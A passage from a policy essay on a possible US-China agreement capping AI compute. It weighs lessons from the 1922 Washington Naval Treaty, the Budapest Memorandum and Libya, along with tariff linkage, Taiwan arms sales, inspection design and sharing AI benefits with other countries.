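Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new 33,800-ton battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, and scrapped an older ship of 20,800 tons instead. This led to further demands. The United States completed two new battleships in place of two old ones, adding 25,200 tons, and Britain won the right to replace four old ships with two modern ones. An exception for one Chinese data centre could lead to similar demands.

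The minutes show that Kato raised the fortifications as part of his difficulty with 60 percent. The American officials who reread them concluded that Article XIX was largely a concession to Japan, though they had a reason to stress the article's value, since Britain was asking them to renew it. The Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported in December 1921 that Japan had accepted the ratio unconditionally and merely pleaded for the *Mutsu*. That report casts doubt on whether the United States secured Japan's consent through a concession, but the minutes are better evidence.

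### What the freeze was worth

A fleet needs fuel and repairs, so its power falls with distance from its bases. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American critique reproduced by Teaching American History, puts Guam 3,300 miles from Hawaii and Manila about 1,500 miles beyond Guam. Both are less than 1,400 miles from Japan's main bases. Without a base in the region, the American battle fleet would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, however many battleships it had.

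The critique estimated that Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines in about two weeks, and that the United States would need about three years to regain a base. It concluded that the argument over a 60 or 70 percent ratio had distracted people from a much larger Japanese gain. Article XIX gave Japan no extra ships, but it made Japan's smaller fleet much stronger where Japan expected to fight, which eroded the cap in a way that tonnage doesn't measure.

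How much Washington gave up depends on what it would otherwise have built. At the meeting Pell recorded, Admiral Standley pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and an army general called them indefensible. If Congress was never going to pay for a great base at Guam, the United States gave up an option it was unlikely to use, while Japan was spared a threat it took seriously. Japan captured Guam within days of entering the war in December 1941, but the treaty had ended five years earlier and the United States had still not built strong defences there.

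Japan also had unusually good reasons to accept. According to the critique, it was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, while the United States was spending less than a tenth. Japan would have fallen further behind if the race had continued. If China expects to catch up in compute, it has a better alternative to a deal than Japan had in 1921, so the same sort of concession would probably do less to persuade it.

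### How codebreaking affected the price

The Americans knew Japan's negotiating limit. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau, funded by the State Department and the army, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the US Army. Among them were secret telegrams giving Japan's negotiators the lowest ratio they could accept. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60 percent with little fear that Kato would go home.

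This removed the information problem Fearon describes for only one side. Its effect on the result is less clear. *United States Cryptologic History*, an official American series, says the intelligence helped push Japan from 70 to 60 percent but that the same ratio might have emerged anyway. Britain and the United States both demanded it and were in a strong position, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit without codebreaking.

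In a compute negotiation, a government that learned the lowest quota the other side would accept could save a great deal of money. But a state that receives only just enough to make it sign has little reason to stay in the agreement when conditions change, and it may feel cheated if it finds out that the other side knew its limit. Herbert Yardley's 1931 book, which described how American codebreakers learned the lowest naval ratio Japan would accept at the Washington Conference of 1921–22, sold well in Japan.

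### Why Japan gave notice in 1934

The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, after the other powers refused its request to do so jointly. Its ambassador explained in a note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". A month earlier, the Press Association's *No Ratios* had reported a speech in which he proposed a common upper limit for all navies.

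Japan's stated complaint was the inferior share itself, as Kato had feared. Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931, and its military leaders had little patience with a treaty that held them below the Americans. At the 1936 meeting, the American diplomat Norman Davis complained that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability and had got extreme instability. The United States declined to renew Article XIX separately, because doing so would have continued its concession after Japan had stopped accepting the ratio.

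The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats this history as a warning against any formal AI agreement. It argues that Japan's withdrawal left the other navies built around limits their rival no longer recognised, and that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. The first point is partly right, because warships last for decades, but Japan's notice ended the treaty for everyone and gave the others two years to prepare. On the second point, a compute quota would count chips, which are easier to hide than battleships but can still be counted. The second objection is stronger if it means that AI capability follows the number of chips less closely than naval power followed tonnage.

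The treaty lasted about thirteen years after ratification, which would be a long time in AI. A compute agreement might reduce the resentment by raising the smaller quota on a fixed schedule, as Plan A does, instead of asking China to accept an inferior ratio indefinitely.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine got no physical limit on anyone's forces. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, as Polskie Radio (2025) notes, although Moscow kept the launch codes. In December 1994, Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up and join the NPT. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. By the summary in the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum*, they promised to:

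- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from using force, and never use nuclear weapons, against it;
- refrain from economic coercion;
- call on the United Nations if Ukraine became a victim of aggression;
- consult one another if questions arose about these commitments.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but they didn't send troops to fight.

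Whether anyone broke the memorandum depends on the government and the promise in question. Czolij (2022) stresses that the three powers affirmed a commitment to respect Ukraine's borders and an obligation not to use force. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* quotes the same words but describes the document as weak from the start, noting that nobody ratified it, the signatories didn't regard it as binding, and it had no mechanism to compel action. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has claimed that Russia promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the list above contradicts him.

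The Jamestown Foundation also emphasizes that the memorandum became "applicable" upon signature, rather than "in force". The United Nations' *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994) does record that it entered into force on the day it was signed. But Ukraine registered it with the UN only in October 2014, months after losing Crimea, and registration alone doesn't determine whether a document is legally binding.

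Each reading seems right about different signatories. Russia broke a clear promise, while the United States and Britain mostly kept theirs, because they had promised to respect Ukraine's sovereignty and to consult, not to defend it. An appeal to the UN Security Council was never likely to help against Russia, which has a veto.

Better legal drafting would probably not have protected Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2014) notes that the memorandum did little more than repeat commitments in the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 declaration on European security, and that Russia later confirmed Ukraine's borders in a friendship treaty that both countries ratified. Russia took Crimea while that treaty was in force. Ukraine had permanently given up its nuclear weapons in return for a promise that Russia had to keep year after year, and no agreement limited the Russian army next door.

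### Libya after 2003

Libya gave up less than Ukraine and received an even vaguer assurance. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. President Bush said that leaders who abandoned such weapons would find an open path to better relations. The United States largely followed through, lifting most of its sanctions in 2004 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006.

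In 2011, Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. American, British and French aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him that October. Defenders of the intervention can fairly say that nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from the consequences of attacking his own population. Critics reply that a ruler who disarms in exchange for normal relations reasonably expects the other side not to help overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry at the time described the 2003 deal as a way of disarming Libya before invading it.

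The critics' case is weak legally but much stronger as a lesson for the next government that receives such an offer, whatever Washington thinks it promised. Libya had never built a nuclear weapon, so nobody knows whether keeping the programme would have deterred the bombing. But China abstained when the Security Council authorised the use of force and later objected that the campaign had gone beyond protecting civilians, so it is likely to remember the case when it hears a broadly worded assurance.

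### Assurances a compute agreement could include

Four assurances would address the danger that a state with more compute uses it against a state with less. They differ greatly in how well the recipient could verify the other side's compliance.

| Assurance | What the recipient can observe | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage of declared data centres | Explosions, power cuts and most large failures | Who caused a failure, and whether subtle errors are deliberate |
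| No use of superior AI against nuclear forces or their command systems | The ships, aircraft and missiles an attack would need | The planning, and any access to its networks the attacker has already gained |
| Shared defensive tools | Whether the tools arrive and work | Better tools the provider keeps, or a hidden flaw in those it shares |
| Limits on military deployment | Numbers and locations of large weapons | The software that runs them |

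To be protected by a promise not to sabotage data centres, China would have to declare where its data centres are, and the declaration would also serve as a list of targets. Sabotage by malicious software would be harder to detect than bombing, because it might make only one training run in ten fail and engineers could blame faulty chips. Joint investigation of serious failures would help, as would dividing the quota among many sites. If China spread 5 million H100-equivalents evenly over 50 data centres, destroying one would eliminate 2 percent of that compute.

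A rival's advantage in AI is more serious if it threatens the smaller state's nuclear forces. If the smaller state keeps four missile submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 20 percent chance of locating each one, the rival finds all four 0.16 percent of the time. If better AI raises the chance for each submarine to 90 percent, the rival finds all four about 66 percent of the time, and the smaller state can no longer count on being able to retaliate. A promise not to use AI this way would be nearly impossible to check, because the analysis could run in any data centre.

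A limit on the hunting forces would be easier to check. If each hunting vessel can attack only one submarine, and the rival may keep only two such vessels in the area, at least two of the four submarines survive even if the AI finds them all. The rival could send more vessels, but the smaller state would have some chance of seeing them coming. A real agreement would also have to cover aircraft, missiles and underwater drones, some of which are small and hard to count. It wouldn't stop an attack on the command network, but the smaller state could guard against one by keeping its command systems off outside networks.

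Defensive tools are the most credible item in the table, because the recipient can test them and keeps much of the benefit if relations break down. But a model that finds flaws in Chinese software can also find them in American software, so handing over the model would strengthen China's ability to attack. The United States could instead run the model and send China reports of the flaws. Each repaired flaw stays repaired, and the erosion ratio is about zero, though China would still wonder which flaws the United States had not reported.

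Limits on military deployment work best when they apply to hardware. Satellite images can show 200 drones at an airfield but not whether a human pilot or an AI system controls them, and a software update could switch them from one to the other in an afternoon. An agreement to keep the number at that airfield below 50 would be worth more than a promise to keep humans in control. Limits of this kind in East Asia would immediately raise the question of Taiwan, one of Beijing's core interests.

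### Whether a decisive lead would make every promise worthless

All these assurances face the problem already raised about penalties. A state with a large enough lead in AI might face no consequences for breaking its word, because it could disable its rival's nuclear forces and do without the rival's trade. More promises wouldn't help, since the same lead would let the stronger state break all of them safely.

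Against written promises, I think the objection succeeds.

An AI lead does less to undermine physical limits that are already in place when the lead appears. A state whose AI system has located a submarine still needs a weapon to sink it, just as the American fleet of 1922 needed a base to fight from, whatever its size. If the weapons don't exist, the leading state has to build them, which gives its rival warning.

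The reply has limits. If a decisive lead required doubling the larger state's compute from 15 million to 30 million H100-equivalents, construction might take 18 months. If inspectors noticed after two months, the smaller state would have 16 months to respond. But if the lead came from a better algorithm running on chips the larger state already had, there might be no warning. Advanced AI could also speed up weapons production. If the base in the earlier example took one year to build instead of four, it would be finished long before the other state's warships.

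Physical limits are therefore most useful if they cover weapons and sensors as well as chips, and if governments agree on them early. In 1922, the United States only had to leave Guam as it was. If it had already built a large base there, Japan would have had to ask for its demolition, and Hughes would have found it much harder to persuade Congress to accept that.

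## Linking compute to trade, Taiwan and other disputes with China

Tariff cuts may be the easiest inducement to add to a compute agreement, because the United States and China already negotiate over tariffs several times a year and a lower tariff doesn't give China any chips. But if the two were linked, any trade dispute could threaten the compute quota. China also has a record of suspending cooperation on one subject because of a dispute about another, usually Taiwan.

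### The 2025 truce and China's leverage over rare earths

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in electric motors, electronics and weapons. China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay. On 9 October 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China announced broad new controls on rare-earth exports. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea.

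The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China suspended the October controls and its retaliatory tariffs, promised export licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. The United States cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points and kept a larger set of tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026. It also suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. Greer has since said that national security export controls are not negotiable in trade talks, but the United States paused one in this deal, which also restored its supply of rare earths.

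Analysts quoted in Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* disagree about what the truce showed. Tobin Marcus of Wolfe Research thinks Beijing used rare earths and a soybean boycott to force American tariffs down. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security describes a de-escalation in which both sides withdrew measures they had taken since January. Both could be right, since rare earths helped China get recent American measures removed, which is less than winning a lasting concession.

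China's commitments have been uncertain too. The White House said the new licences amounted to removing the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023. Yet in May 2026 China was still promising to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Outlook India reports that Greer raised China's mineral commitments again in a call on 6 November. China had also only suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the suspension would expire later that month.

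Under a compute agreement, China's threat to resume building data centres would weaken as its chip factories lost orders, but its ability to withhold minerals would not. That ability would weaken only as other countries opened mines and refineries, which takes years. If Washington demanded unconditional mineral exports as part of the deal, Beijing would lose one of its main reasons to believe American promises.

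### What the $30 billion framework would pay

In May 2026, Trump and Xi created a Board of Trade to manage trade in goods that neither government considers sensitive. In September, each side listed $30 billion of the other's exports for lower tariffs. AP's *US, China Agree To Tariff Cuts On $30 Billion Worth Of Goods* (2026) counts 1,619 American products, including food, coal and medical devices, and 77 Chinese products, including toys and small appliances.

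News' *US, China agree on reciprocal tariff-cut lists covering $30B each in imports* (2026) reports that American officials expect about 90 percent of the listed goods to move to most-favoured-nation rates, the ordinary tariffs countries charge most trading partners. It also reports that China's Commerce Ministry says both sides will cut tariffs simultaneously. But the published documents say only that each government "will consider" the goods for reductions. They set no rates or dates and leave the cuts to each country's domestic procedures, as Mondaq's law-firm article *U.S.-China “30-for-30” Tariff Lists Are Out, But Rates And Timing Are Not* (2026) notes. The board first met on 13 November. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen six days later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* described the tariff deal as undelivered.

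Suppose the United States cuts tariffs on $30 billion of Chinese goods by 20 percentage points to compensate China for a smaller compute quota. Importers would save about $6 billion a year, and if Chinese exporters captured half of that by raising prices, China would gain about $3 billion a year.

| Annual payment to match | Chinese exports that would need the same tariff cut |
|---|---|
| $8.3 billion (compute on a past date plus projects already well under way) | $83 billion |
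| $24.9 billion (forecast compute) | $249 billion |

According to STL.News' *US, China Strike $30 Billion Trade Framework as Deficit Falls* (2026), the United States imported $156.4 billion of Chinese goods in the first seven months of 2026. That is about $268 billion at an annual rate. Tariff cuts could cover the smaller payment, but the larger one would require cuts on nearly everything China sells to America. The estimate leaves out the extra goods China would sell at lower prices, so the true gain is probably somewhat higher.

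The money would carry little risk of eroding the compute cap, because it would reach thousands of exporters first and Beijing would find it harder to redirect than a cash grant.

### Why a tariff promise is hard to rely on

Courts, as well as presidents, can undo a tariff bargain. The US Supreme Court struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, which voided many of those on China, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). If the United States had already agreed to cut those tariffs in exchange for China accepting a smaller compute quota, the ruling would have given China the same tariff relief without the deal, and China might have asked what it was still getting for accepting the quota.

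Washington can also offset a tariff cut by imposing new duties under a different law. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that the administration was planning replacement tariffs while running new investigations under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. The South China Morning Post reported that soon afterwards the US Trade Representative asked companies which Chinese goods should get relief and, on the same day, proposed new duties on 60 economies, including China. An agreement should therefore cap the total tariff rate under all laws rather than cut one particular tariff. China made a similar request at the May summit, saying it hoped Washington would keep tariffs at or below the level agreed in October 2025, according to NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

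The two sides also make their promises for short periods. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025) extended an earlier pause by about three months. The Busan truce lasted a year, and its extension runs only to 10 January 2027. A promise that must be renewed every two months, with a 95 percent chance of renewal each time, has a 74 percent chance of lasting a year and a 21 percent chance of lasting five. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. An act of Congress fixing the maximum tariff rate would be more reliable than an executive promise, but it would need votes from legislators who may dislike both the tariffs and the deal.

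An advantage of tariffs is that either side can respond to a breach quickly and in proportion. If the United States restores a tenth of the tariffs it lifted, China can restore a tenth of its own. Neither has to choose between ignoring the breach and ending the agreement.

### How China has linked cooperation to Taiwan

Beijing calls matters it treats as non-negotiable its "core interests". A Chinese official described Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims, as the "core of China's core interests" (Reuters, *Ahead of Trump-Xi summit, China warns on US arms sales to Taiwan*, 2026).

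John Kerry, the American climate envoy, had hoped to keep cooperation on climate change separate from the wider US-China relationship. In September 2021, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him that the two could not be separated, and compared climate cooperation to an oasis that the surrounding desert would eventually swallow.

Eleven months later, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures that China took in response. It cancelled talks between military commanders and on defence policy, as well as meetings on safety at sea. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal immigration, legal assistance, transnational crime and drugs. Two days before the announcement, the ministry's spokeswoman had said that the visit concerned China's sovereignty and territorial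 integrity, not democracy (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying’s Regular Press Conference on August 3, 2022*, 2022).

China has also linked nuclear talks to Taiwan. The two governments held a round of talks in November 2023, and Washington proposed another. In July 2024, the Chinese spokesman Lin Jian announced that Beijing would "hold off" because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). Lin said the sales had damaged the political atmosphere and that the United States was fully responsible (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). He said China was still open to contact on the basis of "mutual respect" (Asia News Network, *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US*, 2024).

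Beijing got what it asked for after its most recent threat, though the threat may not have been the reason. In September 2026, China told Washington that it would cancel Xi's visit if the United States approved new arms sales first, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Washington left a $14 billion package pending, and the visit went ahead.

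### Cooperation that resumed or continued

Most of these suspensions were temporary. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks in November 2022, about three months after China suspended them, and their envoys produced a joint statement a year later. The two leaders did not agree to restore military talks until November 2023.

In November 2024, four months after the nuclear talks stopped, Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call this the most significant advance in US-China discussions of AI up to then. The understanding shows that China will sometimes cooperate on a sensitive subject while a related dialogue is suspended. But it was a short statement that required no inspectors or regular meetings, so it left little for China to suspend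 later.

Even a very large arms sale doesn't always stop cooperation. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced an $11 billion package for Taiwan, the largest ever. China sanctioned more than 20 American defence companies and held military exercises around the island, according to the newsletter article *Xi Warns of Conflict as Trump Expands Taiwan Arms Pipeline* (Mawyer, 2026). The trade truce survived, and Trump visited Beijing five months later.

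AI talks also continued after the November rule on remote use of American chips, although China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. At a meeting in Shenzhen three days after Washington issued the rule, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control.

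This is weaker evidence of insulation than it looks. Chip controls anger Beijing, but they don't affect its claim to Taiwan. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing sees Trump as its best chance of stopping further controls. Beijing therefore had a reason to be friendly that was unrelated to protecting AI talks from politics. On the same day, the United States, China and Russia pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). The pledge came 28 months after China suspended the earlier nuclear talks, and after Washington held back the $14 billion arms package for months.

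### Principle or leverage?

Chinese officials describe linkage as a matter of law and trust. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that US arms sales to Taiwan seriously violate the two countries' joint communiqués, especially the August 1982 communiqué, in which the United States said it intended to reduce the sales gradually (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024*, 2024). Washington answers that American law requires it to help Taiwan defend itself. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that the Taiwan question bears directly on strategic stability between the two countries. On this view, Beijing can't discuss limits on its own forces with a government that is arming what Beijing regards as a breakaway province.

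He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is one Chinese expert who does not want disputes to spread. He calls trade an anchor for the relationship and says the two countries should manage differences as they arise.

Leverage seems to matter to China as well as principle. None of the eight measures it took in 2022 restricted trade with the United States, which China needed. They mostly stopped talks and police cooperation that Washington wanted at least as much as Beijing did. If China had acted on principle alone, it would presumably have been readier to suspend something it valued itself.

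If China treats its compute quota as a favour to Washington, it will probably suspend its cooperation in the next crisis over Taiwan, as it suspended the climate talks. It is more likely to protect the agreement, as it has protected trade, if the agreement provides a monthly benefit that China would not want to lose. Smaller continuing payments would therefore protect the agreement better than a single large payment at the start.

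Washington also links issues, and has tied some of its tariffs on China to Chinese action against fentanyl. In May 2026, Trump said he was holding the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "in abeyance" and called it a "very good negotiating chip" with China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. Before the trip, senators from both parties had written to him that American support for Taiwan was not up for negotiation. Observers cited in The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026) thought he might be miscalculating if he tried to use the package to pressure Beijing.

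### Concessions over Taiwan as payment

Beijing cares more about Taiwan than about tariffs, so Washington could try offering concessions on Taiwan in exchange for a smaller Chinese compute quota. It could delay arms packages, agree to a ceiling on arms sales or move its official wording on Taiwan closer to China's. The Heritage Foundation (2026) expected China to seek the continued delay of a $14 billion arms package and to try to bring the United States closer to China's position on Taiwan.

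Beijing might not regard any of this as payment. The official whom Reuters quoted also said that Washington is "duty-bound to fulfil" its past commitments on Taiwan. A government that thinks it is owed an end to arms sales may accept the concession and still ask for full compensation for the compute it gives up. In the earlier example, such a concession was worth 80 to the smaller state, but it has no value in a negotiation if that state won't give up anything for it.

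The concession could also damage the cap by making a war over Taiwan more likely, a risk the erosion ratio would not measure. If fewer arms for Taiwan raised the annual chance of a Chinese blockade or invasion from 1 to 2 percent, the chance over ten years would rise from about 10 to 18 percent. Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A war could destroy the factories that supply the larger state or leave them under Chinese control, although China might struggle to run them without foreign parts and engineers.

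Taiwan would bear most of the risk without taking part in the negotiations. Congress would probably resist, and a later president could approve arms sales that an earlier one had withheld. Delay is the most likely concession because it requires no vote or public promise, but Washington would have to keep delaying. In September, analysts already expected it to hold off because Trump and Xi had two more meetings planned that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026). A compute agreement with annual reviews would give Washington a similar reason to delay every year.

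The case for including Taiwan anyway is that Beijing will link it to compute whether or not the treaty mentions it. An open understanding, such as advance notice of arms sales, might keep a surprise sale from leading China to halt inspections. Notice is a much smaller concession than a ceiling on sales, but it would give China more time to threaten retaliation.

### How an arms sale could stop inspections

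Suppose the compute agreement has worked for two years under the earlier quotas of 15 million and 5 million H100-equivalents. The smaller state's factories make 1 million a year, and inspectors watch it retire an equal number of old chips. In return, it gets lower tariffs.

1. Washington approves a large arms sale to Taiwan.
2. Beijing suspends inspectors' visits. It says that it will keep to its quota and that Washington is responsible for the interruption.
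3. Washington can no longer verify the quota, so it suspends the tariff cuts.
4. Beijing says that Washington has stopped paying and that it no longer has to retire old chips.

Both governments can defend each of their steps, and perhaps neither intended to end the agreement. Stopping inspections is an attractive response for Beijing because it worries Washington a great deal and China loses almost nothing by it.

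The damage depends on how long the inspectors stay away. The table uses the lengths of past interruptions and assumes the worst case, in which the smaller state keeps all its old chips running from the first day.

| Interruption | Precedent | Smaller state's compute at the end | Erosion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Climate talks, 2022 | 5.25 million | 0.08 |
| 15 months | Military talks, 2022–23 | 6.25 million | 0.42 |
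| 28 months | Time from the nuclear suspension to the Shenzhen pledge | 7.33 million | 0.78 |

A short interruption in inspections does little harm, and returning inspectors could check the records they missed. After a year without them, the smaller state could pass 6 million, the level the larger state feared most in an earlier hypothetical. Washington wouldn't know whether it had, but might assume so and exceed its own limit.

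Negotiators should expect U.S. arms sales to Taiwan to interrupt inspections at least once. If Washington approved one major arms package a year and each had a 25 percent chance of stopping inspections, the chance of five years without an interruption would be about 24 percent.

### Insulation, separate agreements or broad linkage

Under an insulation clause, disputes on other subjects don't justify suspending the agreement. The clause might let a party stop inspections only after a breach of the compute rules and 90 days' notice. Parties give up little by accepting the clause, and it makes a suspension harder to defend to other countries.

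But a government that is angry enough can ignore it. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and cited American support for Ukraine. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and Washington called the move legally invalid, but inspections did not resume. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but without inspections the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to check.

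Technical protection would help more than legal wording alone. Sealed cameras, electricity meters and automatic counts of retired chips could keep running while inspectors were away. If they limited hidden growth to a tenth of the worst case, a 15-month interruption would add 125,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.25 million. Beijing could still disconnect the equipment, but that would look much more like a breach than postponing a visit would.

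Mutual dependence offers even stronger protection. American and Russian crews continued to run the International Space Station after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because each side's modules did work that the other's couldn't easily replace. A compute agreement could create similar dependence by requiring the same inspectors to approve large training runs in both countries. If Beijing sent the inspectors away, neither country could get new runs approved.

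Separate agreements would put compute, tariffs and minerals in different texts with different officials. The two governments already do this to some extent. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) says the Board of Trade covers only non-sensitive goods. But the first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both, so a collapse of the trade talks could easily interrupt the AI dialogue too.

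The case for separating compute rules from trade and other disputes is strongest where each side would accept the rules without compensation. The China Focus essay argues that AI safety rules can succeed where trade pressure failed, because only about two dozen organisations build the leading models and both countries are exposed to the same catastrophic risks. That seems plausible for a duty to report dangerous incidents, but less convincing for an unequal quota, which the state with the smaller share would reject without compensation. If the quota is legally separate from the tariff cut offered in exchange, Washington has no obligation to keep tariffs low while China limits its compute.

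Broad linkage instead makes compute, trade, minerals and perhaps security parts of one bargain. Breaking any part then puts the whole bargain at risk, which should make both governments more careful. It also gives the state with the smaller quota leverage that doesn't depend on AI. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that Beijing wants a longer trade truce, fewer export controls and American pressure on Taiwan, so a wide agenda would give it more reasons to sign.

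The drawback of linkage is that a dispute in one area can end agreements in all the others. Suppose five subjects each have a 5 percent annual chance of a dispute serious enough to end cooperation on that subject. A separate compute agreement has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, while a package that fails if any part fails has a 28 percent chance. The package is as likely to last as the separate agreement only if the higher stakes reduce the annual risk for each subject to about 1 percent. China's record gives little reason to expect such a large reduction where Taiwan is concerned.

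| Design | Effect of an arms sale on inspections | What keeps the payer paying |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation clause | None, if Beijing honours the clause | The smaller state may stop complying if payment stops |
| Separate agreements | None in law, though political pressure remains | Nothing in the compute agreement |
| Broad linkage | Inspections may stop with everything else | The risk of losing the whole package |

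The best design probably links compute to only one or two payments and includes a clause that keeps inspections going during disputes. If Washington raised tariffs above the agreed maximum, Beijing could expand its quota by a fixed amount, for example 100,000 H100-equivalents for each month of the breach, but inspectors would continue to count its chips. If Beijing exceeded its quota, Washington could restore tariffs on a fixed schedule. An arms sale to Taiwan would not trigger either response.

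Beijing would still want to show its anger after an arms sale. In 2022, it showed anger mainly by cancelling meetings and working-level cooperation. If a compute agreement included regular ministerial visits and research exchanges, China could cancel those publicly and let the inspectors stay. Washington also has a reason to keep some contact going. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, argues in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks show the United States where Chinese AI is heading, which would be harder to learn after walking out.

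## Compensating states without frontier AI developers

Even if the United States and China agreed on a compute cap, other countries could undermine it. Suppose a country outside the agreement hosts 1 million H100-equivalents and rents half of them to companies from the state with the smaller quota. That state regains 500,000 of the 3 million units it gave up, an erosion ratio of 0.17, and six such hosts would restore all 3 million. A treaty could count rented chips towards the user's quota, but inspectors can only count the chips if the host gives them access. The US rule of November 2026 on renting to Chinese companies doesn't need the hosts' consent, but it only works on hosts that want American chips.

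Most of these countries have no company that trains leading AI models, so they would receive almost nothing under the methods for pricing forgone compute. A country that owns 20,000 chips and accepts a quota of 100,000 keeps all its current compute but gives up the option of building a large AI industry later. If there were a 10 percent chance that it would otherwise have wanted 1 million chips, its expected loss would be 90,000 chips, worth about $750 million a year at the earlier net value of $8.3 billion per million chips. However, nobody could verify the 10 percent figure. It would be cheaper to let the quota rise automatically once the country had used most of it and passed a security inspection.

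Many governments also want influence over how AI develops. They fear depending on foreign AI for public services and industry while having no say in its development, and payments don't give them one.

### Three ways to share the benefits of AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what countries with leading AI developers could offer other countries. It describes three approaches.

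| What the provider shares | Main advantages | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources: compute, training for engineers, data and training methods | The recipient can build AI for its own languages and needs | Misuse, more competition at the frontier, high cost |
| Access to AI systems: subsidies, lower prices or open models | The recipient avoids the cost of developing models, and AI companies gain customers | Misuse, poor internet connections, dependence on the provider |
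| Financial proceeds: part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them | The recipient can spend the money on anything | Resistance from shareholders and voters, disputes over who receives the money |

Development resources come closest to giving a country control over its own AI. But each resource is of little use without the others, since a country with 50,000 chips and few engineers would leave many chips idle. Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing technology makes a race more likely, because it gives a country that was too far behind to compete a chance of winning.

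Access to AI models is easier to provide, though it may not reach many people. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet access. Offering access to models may also be a weak inducement, because free models are already nearly as good as the best ones.

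Money is the most flexible benefit but perhaps the least likely to arrive. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Governments could instead tax the companies and increase foreign aid, but only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

A provider that can withdraw a benefit can also use it to pressure the recipient over unrelated matters. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave a country more vulnerable than if it had never received the benefit.

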